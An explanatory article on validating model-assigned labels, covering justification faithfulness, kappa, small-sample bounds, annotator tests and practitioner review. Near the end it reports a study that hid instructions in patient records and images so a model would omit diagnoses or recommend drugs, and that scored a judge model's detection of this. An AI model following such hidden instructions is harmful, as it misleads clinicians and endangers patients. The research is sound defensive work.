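# Hybrid human–machine validation of automated labels: expert review, practitioner cross-validation and unfounded model justifications

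## What is being checked when people validate labels made by a model?

In hybrid human–machine validation, a language model sorts texts into categories and people then check some or all of its work. Researchers and public bodies use the method for collections too large for people to read in full, such as incident reports, benchmark questions, clinical records and transcripts of other models. The checkers may be experts, who have specialist knowledge of the subject or of the category definitions, or practitioners, who do the work that the categories describe, such as physicians or lawyers. In practitioner cross-validation, several practitioners answer independently and researchers compare their answers with the model's and with one another's. This is unrelated to statistical cross-validation, which splits a dataset into folds. Models now often write a short reason for each category they assign,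 so the checker also has to assess the reason and may be persuaded by it.

A dispute over an airline ticket shows the parts. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to The Register's *Air Canada must pay damages after chatbot lies to grieving passenger* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who bought a normal ticket could claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow retroactive claims and refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal, which ruled against the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered it to pay CA$812.02.

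The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* gathers six news reports of the case, files it under risk category 3.1, "False or misleading information", and notes that a machine chose the category. That category is a *label*, the category or score that a labeller assigns to one item. The *codebook* is the set of written definitions and rules for assigning labels. Here it comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page reproduces its definitions.

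The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a separate monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), has a different label, "AI incident", and a paragraph of reasons that a model wrote. The model wrote that the chatbot is an AI system and that its "incorrect output directly led to harm to the customer". Such a reason is a *justification*, which papers also call a rationale or an explanation. Neither entry shows a *reference label* (often called a gold label or ground truth), which is the human label that researchers score a model's label against.

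### Correctness, support and faithfulness

A person who reviews the Air Canada entry could be checking whether the label is right under the codebook (correctness), whether the justification follows from the item (support), or whether the stated reason produced the label (faithfulness). A review that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

Whether a label is correct depends on the codebook as much as on the facts. MIT's category 3.1 covers systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect information, and category 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that fail to perform reliably. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy fits both. In a Spanish-language test copy of the AI Incident Database, the entry for the same case, *Incidente 639*, has four news reports instead of six, and its machine label is 7.3. Rereading the tribunal's decision would not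 settle which label is correct, because the tribunal ruled on negligence, not on risk categories.

A more precise codebook does settle which label fits the Air Canada case. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used models to label 9,001 AI incidents and gives tie-breaking rules for close calls. Wrong information that misled someone is labelled 3.1, while a wrong action or function, such as a robot's error or an agent deleting files, is labelled 7.3. Under that rule the case belongs in 3.1, so labelling it 7.3 is a mistake.

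A model can justify a correct label with a false claim, or a wrong label with an accurate quotation. Suppose a model labels the Air Canada case 3.1 and gives as its reason that the chatbot linked to a web page with an invented refund policy. The label is right, but the reason is false, because by Air Canada's own account the linked page gave the correct policy. Now suppose the model answers 7.3 and quotes the tribunal's finding that Air Canada had not taken "reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The quotation is exact, but the label is wrong. To catch both errors, a reviewer has to check the label and the justification.

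The OECD's actual justification falls somewhere between these extremes. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident by a closed list of harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights and legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Moffatt lost money, so whether the case is an incident depends on whether an overpayment counts as harm to property. The label is probably right (the monitor also tags the harm as "Economic/Property"), but the justification mentions only harm to a person and doesn't address that question.

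Faithfulness is harder to judge because a reason can be true and relevant without having played any part in producing the label. The OECD has used a two-model method since November 2024 and is extending it to older entries. A smaller model uses a summary of each event to filter out those that seem unrelated, and a larger model reclassifies the rest. The two models then classify each news article about an event in the same way, and if the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one. The Air Canada paragraph doesn't mention a vote among articles, so if the entry went through this procedure, the paragraph is at best a partial account of how the entry got its label.

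Allmendinger and colleagues require a verbatim quotation from the source for every label, and they void any label whose quotation does not appear there. Their coders are also not allowed to use general knowledge. This is a good guard against invented evidence, but it would not catch the mistaken 7.3, whose quotation is accurate. The rule also does not establish faithfulness, which would require the quotation to have helped produce the label. For a few of their published examples, the researchers added quotations while preparing the appendix, after the labels existed, so those quotations cannot have produced the labels, though they may support them.

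Reading a model's stated reason is not enough to show whether that reason influenced the label. Someone has to change something and observe how the model responds. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the faithfulness of model reasoning, does this by giving the model counterfactual reasoning and comparing the reasoning, explanation and answer that follow. A justification is *unfounded* if the item does not support it or if it does not reflect what produced the label.

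Reviewers can agree about an answer but not about the reasons for it, so a measure of agreement on decisions cannot substitute for one on justifications. For *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions under written rules, human reviewers examined 360 model responses that software had also scored. Human and automatic judgements matched on every final decision, but on only 87.1% of judgements about whether individual conditions held and 81.5% of judgements about how the conditions combined.

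*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) instructs a judge to rate the final answer and the rationale independently. In one case, a model judge passed a rationale that a human auditor rejected because it classified a number in a way that contradicted the fact that 18.13 is less than 18.5. Overall, the model judge agreed with the human on 94.6% of the reasoning ratings across 400 outputs.

### What the reviewer sees

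Review designs differ in what the reviewer sees before answering. In *blind review*, the reviewer labels the item without seeing the model's label or justification. In *open review*, the reviewer first sees the model's label, with or without its justification.

For part of their check, Allmendinger and colleagues had a human coder label a random sample of 100 passages from company filings without seeing the model's answers. This blind review tests only whether the labels are correct. The reviewer doesn't see the model's justifications, so a blind study can report excellent labels without examining any of the written reasons for them.

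*Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) is an example of open review with the label alone. Annotators read 100 Reddit posts, compared a model's label for the type of peer support with their own judgement, and disagreed with nine of the labels. The 91% agreement is hard to interpret because, although annotators would have chosen the same label unprompted for some posts, they may have accepted the label on others because it seemed defensible. Because the annotators read separate subsets of the posts, the study also could not measure how often two people would have agreed with each other.

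Open review has a further weakness when an item can carry several labels, because the labels on the screen draw reviewers' attention away from any that are missing. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 research papers that models had tagged with methodological concerns. They checked each proposed tag against the paper and the codebook, and also searched each paper for concerns the models had missed.

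Showing reviewers the justification along with the label makes errors easier to diagnose. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that produces the machine labels in the AI Incident Database and stores a short justification for every decision. Spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and Mylius could usually see from the stored justification what had gone wrong. This is the only basic design that lets a reviewer judge whether the justification is supported, but the reviewer also sees the model's argument before forming a view.

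Blind review takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, then assigned labels with the model's answers removed. The blind round took about 50% longer, and agreement fell slightly. The study had only two annotators, 40 fragments and no written definitions of the labels, so it is better evidence of how much time blind review adds than of how a visible label influences reviewers. A reviewer can also record a blind label before opening the model's justification, which keeps the two judgements separate but makes the session longer.

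### Raw agreement and kappa

Most validation studies boil down to a number for how often the model and the reviewer coincide. *Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. The trouble is that two people who label at random will sometimes coincide, and they will coincide very often if almost every item falls into one category. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

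κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

In a hypothetical example, a model and a reviewer each answer yes or no to whether each of 100 incident reports describes a physical injury. They agree on yes for 5 reports and on no for 85. Of the remaining 10, only the model answers yes on 5, and only the reviewer answers yes on the other 5.

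| | Reviewer: yes | Reviewer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Model: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (5 + 85) / 100 = 0.90. Each labeller answers yes 10% of the time, so if their answers were independent, both would answer yes on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the items and no on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

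The drop from a raw agreement of 0.90 to a kappa of 0.44 reflects real disagreement about injuries. At least one labeller saw an injury in 15 reports, and both saw one in only 5 of those. A model that labelled every report as having no injury would also reach a raw agreement of 0.90 with this reviewer, but its kappa would be 0. If injuries had been as common as non-injuries, with 45 joint yeses and 45 joint noes, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

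Published studies show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the model Gemini judged whether the reasoning of robot-controlling models was faithful, and four people labelled 100 of the same reasoning traces. Gemini matched the human majority on 87–95% of traces across five checks, while kappa ranged from 0.385 to 0.720. Allmendinger and colleagues had two models assess whether company filings described the harm in 94 incidents. The two models agreed on match or mismatch 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. Each model found only five mismatches, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.

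Researchers may choose kappa because they expect a lopsided dataset. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) did so when testing model judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The best judge reached an overall kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across judges and individual criteria, so an overall figure can hide a judge's weakness on a particular criterion.

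In its expert review, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses a common scale that calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. These terms call for some caution because kappa depends on how common each category is, as the injury example shows. The same value therefore reflects different performance in a balanced sample than in a lopsided one.

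*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses when the categories have an order, as severity scores do. The usual quadratic version increases the penalty with the square of the distance, so a rating three steps off counts nine times as much as one that is one step off.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Kappa corrects for the agreement two labellers would reach by chance, but not for agreement that comes from making the same mistakes. Suppose two labellers each get 90 of 100 yes/no items right. If their errors fall on different items, they disagree on 20 and their raw agreement is 0.80. If they get the same 10 items wrong, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1, although each labeller's accuracy is still 90%.

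Labellers with something in common are likely to share errors. Allmendinger and colleagues coded incidents with a larger and a smaller Claude model, both from Anthropic, and the kappa between the two for risk type was 0.88–0.90. This is good evidence that the codebook gives repeatable results but weaker evidence that the results are right, so the comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents, where kappa across the labels was 0.92, matters more. Dhar and colleagues used models from two different developers, which gave identical sets of tags to 217 of the 257 papers, for a kappa of 0.835. They note that this figure does not measure accuracy, and they checked all 257 papers by hand, including those on which the models agreed.

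Human reference labels can have the same problem, because people who work from the same codebook are all affected by its gaps. Two careful reviewers using only the MIT definitions could both file the Air Canada case under 7.3 and record perfect agreement, even though both labels would be wrong under the rule that separates wrong information from wrong action.

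## How do expert reviews establish whether the labels are good enough?

When a collection is too large to read, researchers usually have experts check a sample and then trust the model with the rest. The standard design has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a sample of items from the collection.
2. Experts label each sampled item independently, in a blind review.
3. The experts discuss the items on which they disagree and settle on one label for each. These become the reference labels.
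4. The researchers run the model on the same items and score its labels against the reference labels.
5. If the score is high enough, the model labels everything else and nobody checks the results.

Step 5 extends a finding about a few items to thousands of others. Whether that is safe depends on the sample, the reference labels, and what the researchers compare the score with when they call it high enough.

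### From 597 benchmark questions to 194,955

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked whether popular AI benchmarks test for the risks that European regulators care about. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act lists 13 capabilities of general-purpose models, such as evading human oversight, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate. The team collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had to decide which of these 22 categories each question tests. A question can have several labels or none. For example, the labelling model marked one box-pushing puzzle only as a test of long-horizon planning.

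The sample had 597 questions, drawn from each benchmark roughly in proportion to its size, with a minimum of 30. MMLU (a large set of exam questions) supplied 317, BBQ (a test of social bias) supplied 160, and the other four supplied 30 each. Five experts in AI safety, evaluation, ethics and regulation first labelled 20 practice questions together to agree on how to read the definitions, then worked alone. At least two experts labelled about 120 of the questions, and the team discussed every disagreement. The protocol required only one expert for each of the other questions, so most of the reference labels may be one person's judgement.

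The team then tried three models on the sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and the team used it to label the whole corpus. Its recall for capabilities was 0.76, so it missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts had assigned.

These scores are good enough for the study's broad conclusion. The model labelled more than 100,000 questions as relevant to hallucination and 31 as relevant to offensive cyber capabilities, and labelling errors seem unlikely to reverse a ratio of over 3,000 to one. Prandi and colleagues also report that five categories have no questions at all: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. The sample is too small to support their much stronger claim that the zeros for the first three "would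 hold true even with a significant margin of error".

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a model mislabels a share *p* of the items in a collection. The probability that *n* randomly drawn items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound with 95% confidence.

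For 597 questions the bound is 3/597, or about 0.5%, which is roughly 980 of the 194,955 questions in the corpus. So even if the model's labels had matched the experts' on every sampled question, the model could still have mislabelled that many in the corpus, and all of them could have been about evading oversight. That is more than the number it labelled as long-horizon planning (851), and over 30 times the number it labelled as offensive cyber capabilities.

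The actual evidence is weaker than this, because the model did make errors on the sample. Rare categories are also harder to check, because experts can only test whether a model recognises a category if the sample contains examples of it. If the corpus held 100 questions about evading oversight, a random sample of 597 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. The kappa of 0.75 would then describe how well the model recognises other capabilities.

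Such questions seem most likely in Humanity's Last Exam, where the sample is thinnest. The team added this recent set of 2,500 expert-written questions to see whether newer benchmarks fit the regulation better than established ones, but the sample included only 30 of them. Finding no errors in 30 labels is compatible with an error rate of just under 10%, or about 240 questions in that benchmark.

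The evidence does support a more modest claim, such as the one in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which builds on the study and credits it with finding "substantial coverage gaps". To defend a count of zero, the researchers could write questions that clearly belong in each empty category and check that the model labels them correctly. They could also search the corpus for likely candidates and read them.

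A good overall kappa doesn't show that the labels are accurate in each category that does have questions, either. The model labelled 9,502 questions as testing whether an AI system can process multiple modalities, such as images and audio, which is 81% of all its capability labels. Prandi and colleagues themselves call the number highly misleading, since most of the questions only describe something visual in words, such as the diagram in a geometry problem. The experts may have labelled such questions the same way, in which case the reference labels contain the same mistake, or the model was mostly wrong in this category despite the good overall kappa.

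### Ten incidents and a revised prompt

The AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project, uses a language model to label the reports in the AI Incident Database. Its first checks were informal spot checks. In those of April 2025, Mylius found that the model and the human differed slightly on severity for about a fifth of incidents and were much further apart on a few others, some of which had sparse or inconsistent source reports. Differences were more common for harms that depend on how a report is worded than for harms that can be counted. Spot checks like these are a good way to learn what goes wrong, but they don't yield an error rate unless the checker states how many incidents were checked and how they were chosen. Mylius asked readers to treat the tracker's trends as illustrative until a proper study was done.

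MIT's pilot, published in June 2026, follows the standard design on a very small scale. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of 10 incidents and labelled them under five taxonomies, using the same instructions as the model and no outside knowledge. They then discussed their disagreements and produced consensus labels, which MIT used to score eight models.

| Taxonomy | Ratings from 10 incidents | Agreement between the two reviewers | Models against the consensus, original prompt |
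|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (10 types of harm each) | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Several at or above the reviewers' figure |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Four of eight below zero |
| Cause | 30 (3 questions each) | Exact match | All comfortably above |
| Risk domain | 10 | Exact match | Most close to the reviewers' figure |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Some short by about one incident |

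Agreement between the human reviewers is low. Their weighted kappa for harm severity was 0.31, which means that two informed people with the same instructions often gave different scores. A model can therefore reach the human level of agreement on severity without being reliable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2 had negative kappas on the EU AI Act risk level. With only 10 incidents, one changed label moves the exact-match score by 10 percentage points and can move weighted kappa by more, so the individual scores mean little. Still, four poor results on the same taxonomy suggest a shared cause, and MIT concluded that the models had trouble distinguishing the definitions of the risk levels.

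MIT then revised the prompt. It had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons for their risk ratings, especially where the ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications. MIT tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five taxonomies.

MIT tested the new prompts on the same 10 incidents that the errors came from. The score would therefore rise whether a clarification stated a general rule missing from the original prompt or just happened to fix those incidents. Only a test on incidents not used in the revision can distinguish the two.

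Trying several prompts and keeping the best also inflates the result, even if nobody looks at the errors. Suppose six prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%. Each has a 17% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 incidents right. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 67%. Prompts tested on the same incidents tend to succeed and fail together, so the real effect of picking the best is smaller, but writing the prompts in response to known errors raises the score further. Prandi and colleagues also chose the best of three models on the same sample they used to report its accuracy, but that sample had 597 questions, so chance had much less effect on the choice.

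The usual remedy is a *held-out set*, labelled items that nobody uses while adjusting the system. MIT plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for this purpose and to enlarge the study. Until then, the pilot is more useful for choosing which prompts and models to test properly than for estimating the database's accuracy. Even 10 correct labels out of 10 would be compatible with an error rate of 26%. MIT also did not draw the 10 incidents at random. It took one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common, so they cover a useful range of cases but are not representative.

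MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 repeated its own labels 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. This check needs no experts. If only one label is right, a model that gives an incident two different labels must be wrong at least once, but consistent labels can also be wrong.

People who use the tracker may get a more confident impression. In MIT's *incident timeline*, the developers describe the tool's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", but in MIT's *How is AI harming us?* they say they have not yet completed a systematic validation study. The comparison with two experts would be a problem even with a much larger sample, because it scores the model against expert consensus and the experts against each other.

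### Why matching the human baseline can mislead

In the MIT pilot, the human baseline is the agreement between the two reviewers, and the model's score is its agreement with the consensus they reached after discussion. A consensus usually contains fewer errors than one person's first answers, so the model has the easier comparison.

A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

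0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

Now suppose they discuss their answers and always arrive at the correct one. A model that is also right 80% of the time agrees with this consensus on 80% of the questions. The model is as accurate as each person, yet it appears to beat the human baseline by 12 points. If yes and no are equally common, the humans' kappa is 0.36 and the model's is 0.60. On the scale MIT uses, the humans' agreement is "fair" and the model's is at the top of "moderate".

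In this example, a model that is right only 68% of the time can also pass because it matches the human baseline, although it makes 60% more errors than either person.

The model's gain depends on how well the discussion works. If the two people settle on the right answer whenever at least one of them had it, the consensus is right 96% of the time, and a model with 80% accuracy agrees with it on about 78% of the questions. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, the consensus is no more accurate than either person alone, and the gain disappears. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth when a study reports only the final consensus labels.

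Averaging scores has the same effect as discussion. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) had models rate the technicality and helpfulness of chatbot answers, and checked the ratings against 198 answers with three human ratings each. The models' ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness, both higher than the agreement between individual annotators. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so the models probably benefited from a less noisy target, and they don't conclude that the models are better than people.

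With two reviewers, an easy correction is to score the model against the labels each reviewer gave before the discussion. In the example above, a model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would agree with each reviewer 68% of the time, the same rate at which the reviewers agree with each other. MIT could do this with the labels it already has.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

With three or more annotators, researchers can put the model and a person on an equal footing by scoring both against the same other people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test. For annotators A, B and C it works as follows:

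1. Set A aside. For each item, compare the model's label with the labels from B and C, and compare A's label with them too.
2. Give the model a point if it agrees with B and C at least as well as A does. Give A a point if A agrees with them at least as well as the model does. A tie gives both a point.
3. Calculate the share of items on which each earned a point. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than A's share minus a margin, ε.
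4. Repeat with B set aside and then with C, and adjust the results for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Human labels cost more, so researchers may accept a slightly worse model, and the margin allows for this. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass even if it is worse than the person. Suppose an expert is closer to the other experts on 25% of items, the model is closer on 10%, and they tie on the rest. Counting ties for both, the expert's share is 0.90 and the model's is 0.75. The difference of 0.15 is within the margin for experts, so the model would pass with enough items.

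Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but success varied a lot within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the ten aspects. A model that passes on one category therefore still needs testing on the others.

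The test needs at least three annotators and, its designers estimate, 50 to 100 items. A stricter margin of 0.1 usually requires 100 to 150 items. The MIT pilot had two reviewers and 10 incidents, and *Bench-2-CoP* required a second expert for only a fifth of its sample, so neither study could have used the test as it stands. The requirements are still modest. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) applied the test with three graduate students, sets of 74 and 72 questions, and a margin of 0.15.

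A good result can be hard to interpret when people barely agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people which of two arguments was more persuasive and compared their choices with a model's. The model did at least as well as the excluded person 84.1% of the time. But two people chose the same argument only 56% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. The 84.1% also counts ties in the model's favour. A coin toss would match the excluded person's choice half the time, so even random choices would score above 50% on this measure. The model's 72% agreement with the majority gives a better idea of its performance.

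### Newer tests and rare errors

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In each round, the procedure draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, measures how well the labels agree, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures again. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, the swap lowers agreement by no more than a tenth of the existing human disagreement. For instance, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and agreement may fall by up to 0.04.

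Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model–dataset combinations (35%). The share rises to 47% if a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counts. The higher figure has the same weakness as the MIT prompt revision, because the same items are used to choose the prompt and to test the model. About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass.

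One of their datasets, a collection of small images, has established correct labels, so they could check whether the test identifies accurate models. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer and people mostly find it (their average accuracy was 94%). It is weaker evidence for subjective categories. In simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement in the persuasion study was 0.118 on the same measure.

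A fair comparison can still hide the errors that matter most if they are rare. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied a grammar benchmark made up of sentence pairs. The benchmark's creators had labelled one sentence in each pair as acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs, at most half the judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Tang and Qu tested whether models could find these doubtful labels, scoring models and small panels of people against the same remaining judges.

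When the models chose the better sentence, they agreed with the majority of those judges on 94–95% of pairs, compared with 93% for a panel of five people and 87% for a single person. But the models caught only 9–20% of the doubtful labels, whereas a single person caught 47%. As in the earlier example with rare injuries, a checker could approve every label unread and still reach a raw agreement of about 95%.

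Nineteen pairs are not many, and Tang and Qu's planned comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive. The gap between models and people was smaller in a larger set of 1,693 Quebec French pairs, where the models caught 38–46% of the 112 doubtful labels and a single person caught 50%. Tang and Qu also had models rate each sentence separately, and used one model's ratings to flag suspect pairs in both languages. The false alarms, meaning flagged pairs whose labels people supported, were 18.9 points harder for ten other language models than the other supported pairs. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised those models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, so the cleaned benchmark was easier for the kind of system it was meant to test.

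## What do practitioners add as reviewers?

Practitioners know how their field uses its terms, so they can catch wrong labels that look correct to outsiders. In 2019 Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras published a dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, labelled by whether the court had found a violation. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, report that only 1,143 of the dataset's 5,263 "non-violation" cases belonged in that class. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected the application without deciding whether anyone's rights were violated. A reader who doesn't know the procedure could easily think the court had cleared the state. For their own dataset, Namazov and colleagues had a legal expert specify the filters.

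Counsellors have similar knowledge about emotional support, where a reply can comfort someone while confirming a harmful belief. The codebook in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between soothing a person, reframing their situation and endorsing their view of it. For example, "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed" acknowledges a feeling, whereas "They clearly don't respect you" endorses a guess about someone else's motives as fact.

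Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 chatbot replies to Reddit posts without seeing the labels from two model judges. About three crowd workers also coded each reply. The counselling-trained annotators both found endorsement in 30 instances, and the crowd's majority vote identified 18 of these (60%), compared with 86% for soothing. The crowd also rated friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

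With only 30 instances, the crowd's true detection rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The crowd workers also used a simplified codebook, so some of the gap may come from their instructions. But these were the instances on which both trained annotators agreed, so they were probably among the clearer ones.

The trained annotators had trouble with endorsement too. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsement, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The model judges' kappas with the average of the two annotators were between 0.63 and 0.72 across the three behaviours. As in the MIT pilot, this comparison favours the models, and Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models did better than the people. They also chose the replies to cover low and high levels of endorsement, which tends to produce higher kappas than a random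 sample would.

### When physicians agree with each other but not with the judge

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the patient records and medical images they gave a model. Some instructions told the model to write a reassuring summary that left out the patient's diagnoses. Others told it to recommend aspirin and the blood-pressure drug nifedipine. A judge model read each answer and decided whether it showed signs of tampering.

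Two physicians, a second-year resident and a board-certified specialist, independently rescored 234 answers, including some from untampered cases. They followed the same instructions as the judge and did not see its verdicts.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Answers on which they differed | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 and physician 2 | 93.6% | 15 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
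| Physician 1 and judge | 81.6% | 43 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Physician 2 and judge | 82.1% | 42 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

Hauke and colleagues attribute the judge's low kappas to the rarity of positive labels "rather than genuine disagreement". Rare labels do raise chance agreement and so lower kappa, but the published figures show how large this effect was. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives:

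chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the two physicians, this is (0.936 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.71. The last column of the table shows the results for all three pairs.

Chance agreement was about the same between the two physicians as between physician 1 and the judge, and only slightly higher between physician 2 and the judge. If the judge had matched each physician on 93.6% of the answers, its kappas would have been 0.78 with physician 1 and 0.74 with physician 2. Rarity therefore explains at most about 0.04 of the gap. The rest arises because the judge differed from each physician almost three times as often as the physicians differed from each other.

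Positives were also more common than the roughly 11% that Hauke and colleagues suggest. The agreement figures imply that physician 1 flagged about 48 answers and physician 2 about 33, an average of 17%. At a rate of 11%, 93.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.67 instead of 0.78. The judge also flagged about 33 answers, but physician 2 had flagged only about 12 of them.

Hauke and colleagues call the judge a "faithful, if conservative" substitute for a human reader. It was more conservative than the physicians on drug recommendations made from images. Under two ways of hiding the instruction, it flagged 53% and 21% of tampered answers, while the physicians flagged 87% and 74% on average. In the first version, 18 of the 19 answers cited an "institutional prescribing note" to justify the drug, but the judge flagged only 10. When the tampering removed diagnoses, the judge was less conservative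 than the physicians. It flagged 10 of the 38 tampered answers based on images, whereas the physicians flagged almost none of the answers in that task.

Hauke and colleagues asked whether a text description of the model's internal activity reveals tampering that is not apparent from the answer. For missing diagnoses, the physicians' results support this, because the physicians found almost no tampering when they read the answers. For drug recommendations made from images, the judge flagged 95% and 79% of cases from the internal activity, which is not significantly better than the physicians did from the answers alone. The advantage of using the internal activity looks much larger when the comparison is with the judge's own scores on the answers.

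The physicians did not notice missing diagnoses because they never saw the patient records. In one case, the untampered answer named a kidney cancer and the tampered one contained only general reassurance. A physician who compared the tampered answer with the record would notice that the cancer was missing and know how the omission could harm the patient. Hauke and colleagues withheld the records to test whether physicians could detect the tampering from the answer alone, but practitioners who are supposed to find omissions need the source material.

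### Asking for missing labels

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), researchers at the online therapy company BetterHelp, gave their reviewers the source and asked them directly what the model had missed. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* used Claude Opus 4.5 to tag stigmatising statements in the reasoning of eight models, including its own, about fictional people, most of whom had symptoms of a mental health condition. Two clinicians then reviewed 100 pieces of reasoning in an open review, where they saw the description of the person, the tags, and the model's severity score and short explanation for each tag. They could mark a tag as wrong, mark its severity as more than one point off on a five-point scale, or report a missing tag.

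After the clinicians discussed their differences, the count was 98 correct tags, 5 wrong ones and 9 missing ones. The judge's precision (the share of its tags that were correct) was 98/103, or 95%, and its recall (the share of correct tags it found) was 98/107, or 92%. If the clinicians could only have accepted or rejected tags, the researchers would have found only 5 of the 14 errors.

Counting missing tags also changed which model looked better. On the first 30 pieces of reasoning, a small sample, Gemini 3 Pro had 27 correct tags, 1 wrong and 6 missing. It would have looked better than Opus 4.5 if reviewers had counted only wrong tags, because its precision of 96% is slightly higher, but its recall is only 82%.

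Clinical knowledge matters because some stigmatising statements sound like sensible medical advice. One model wrote of a man with symptoms of schizophrenia, "His current state requires treatment, not socializing". The clinicians gave this statement the highest severity score because it presents medical care and a social life as incompatible.

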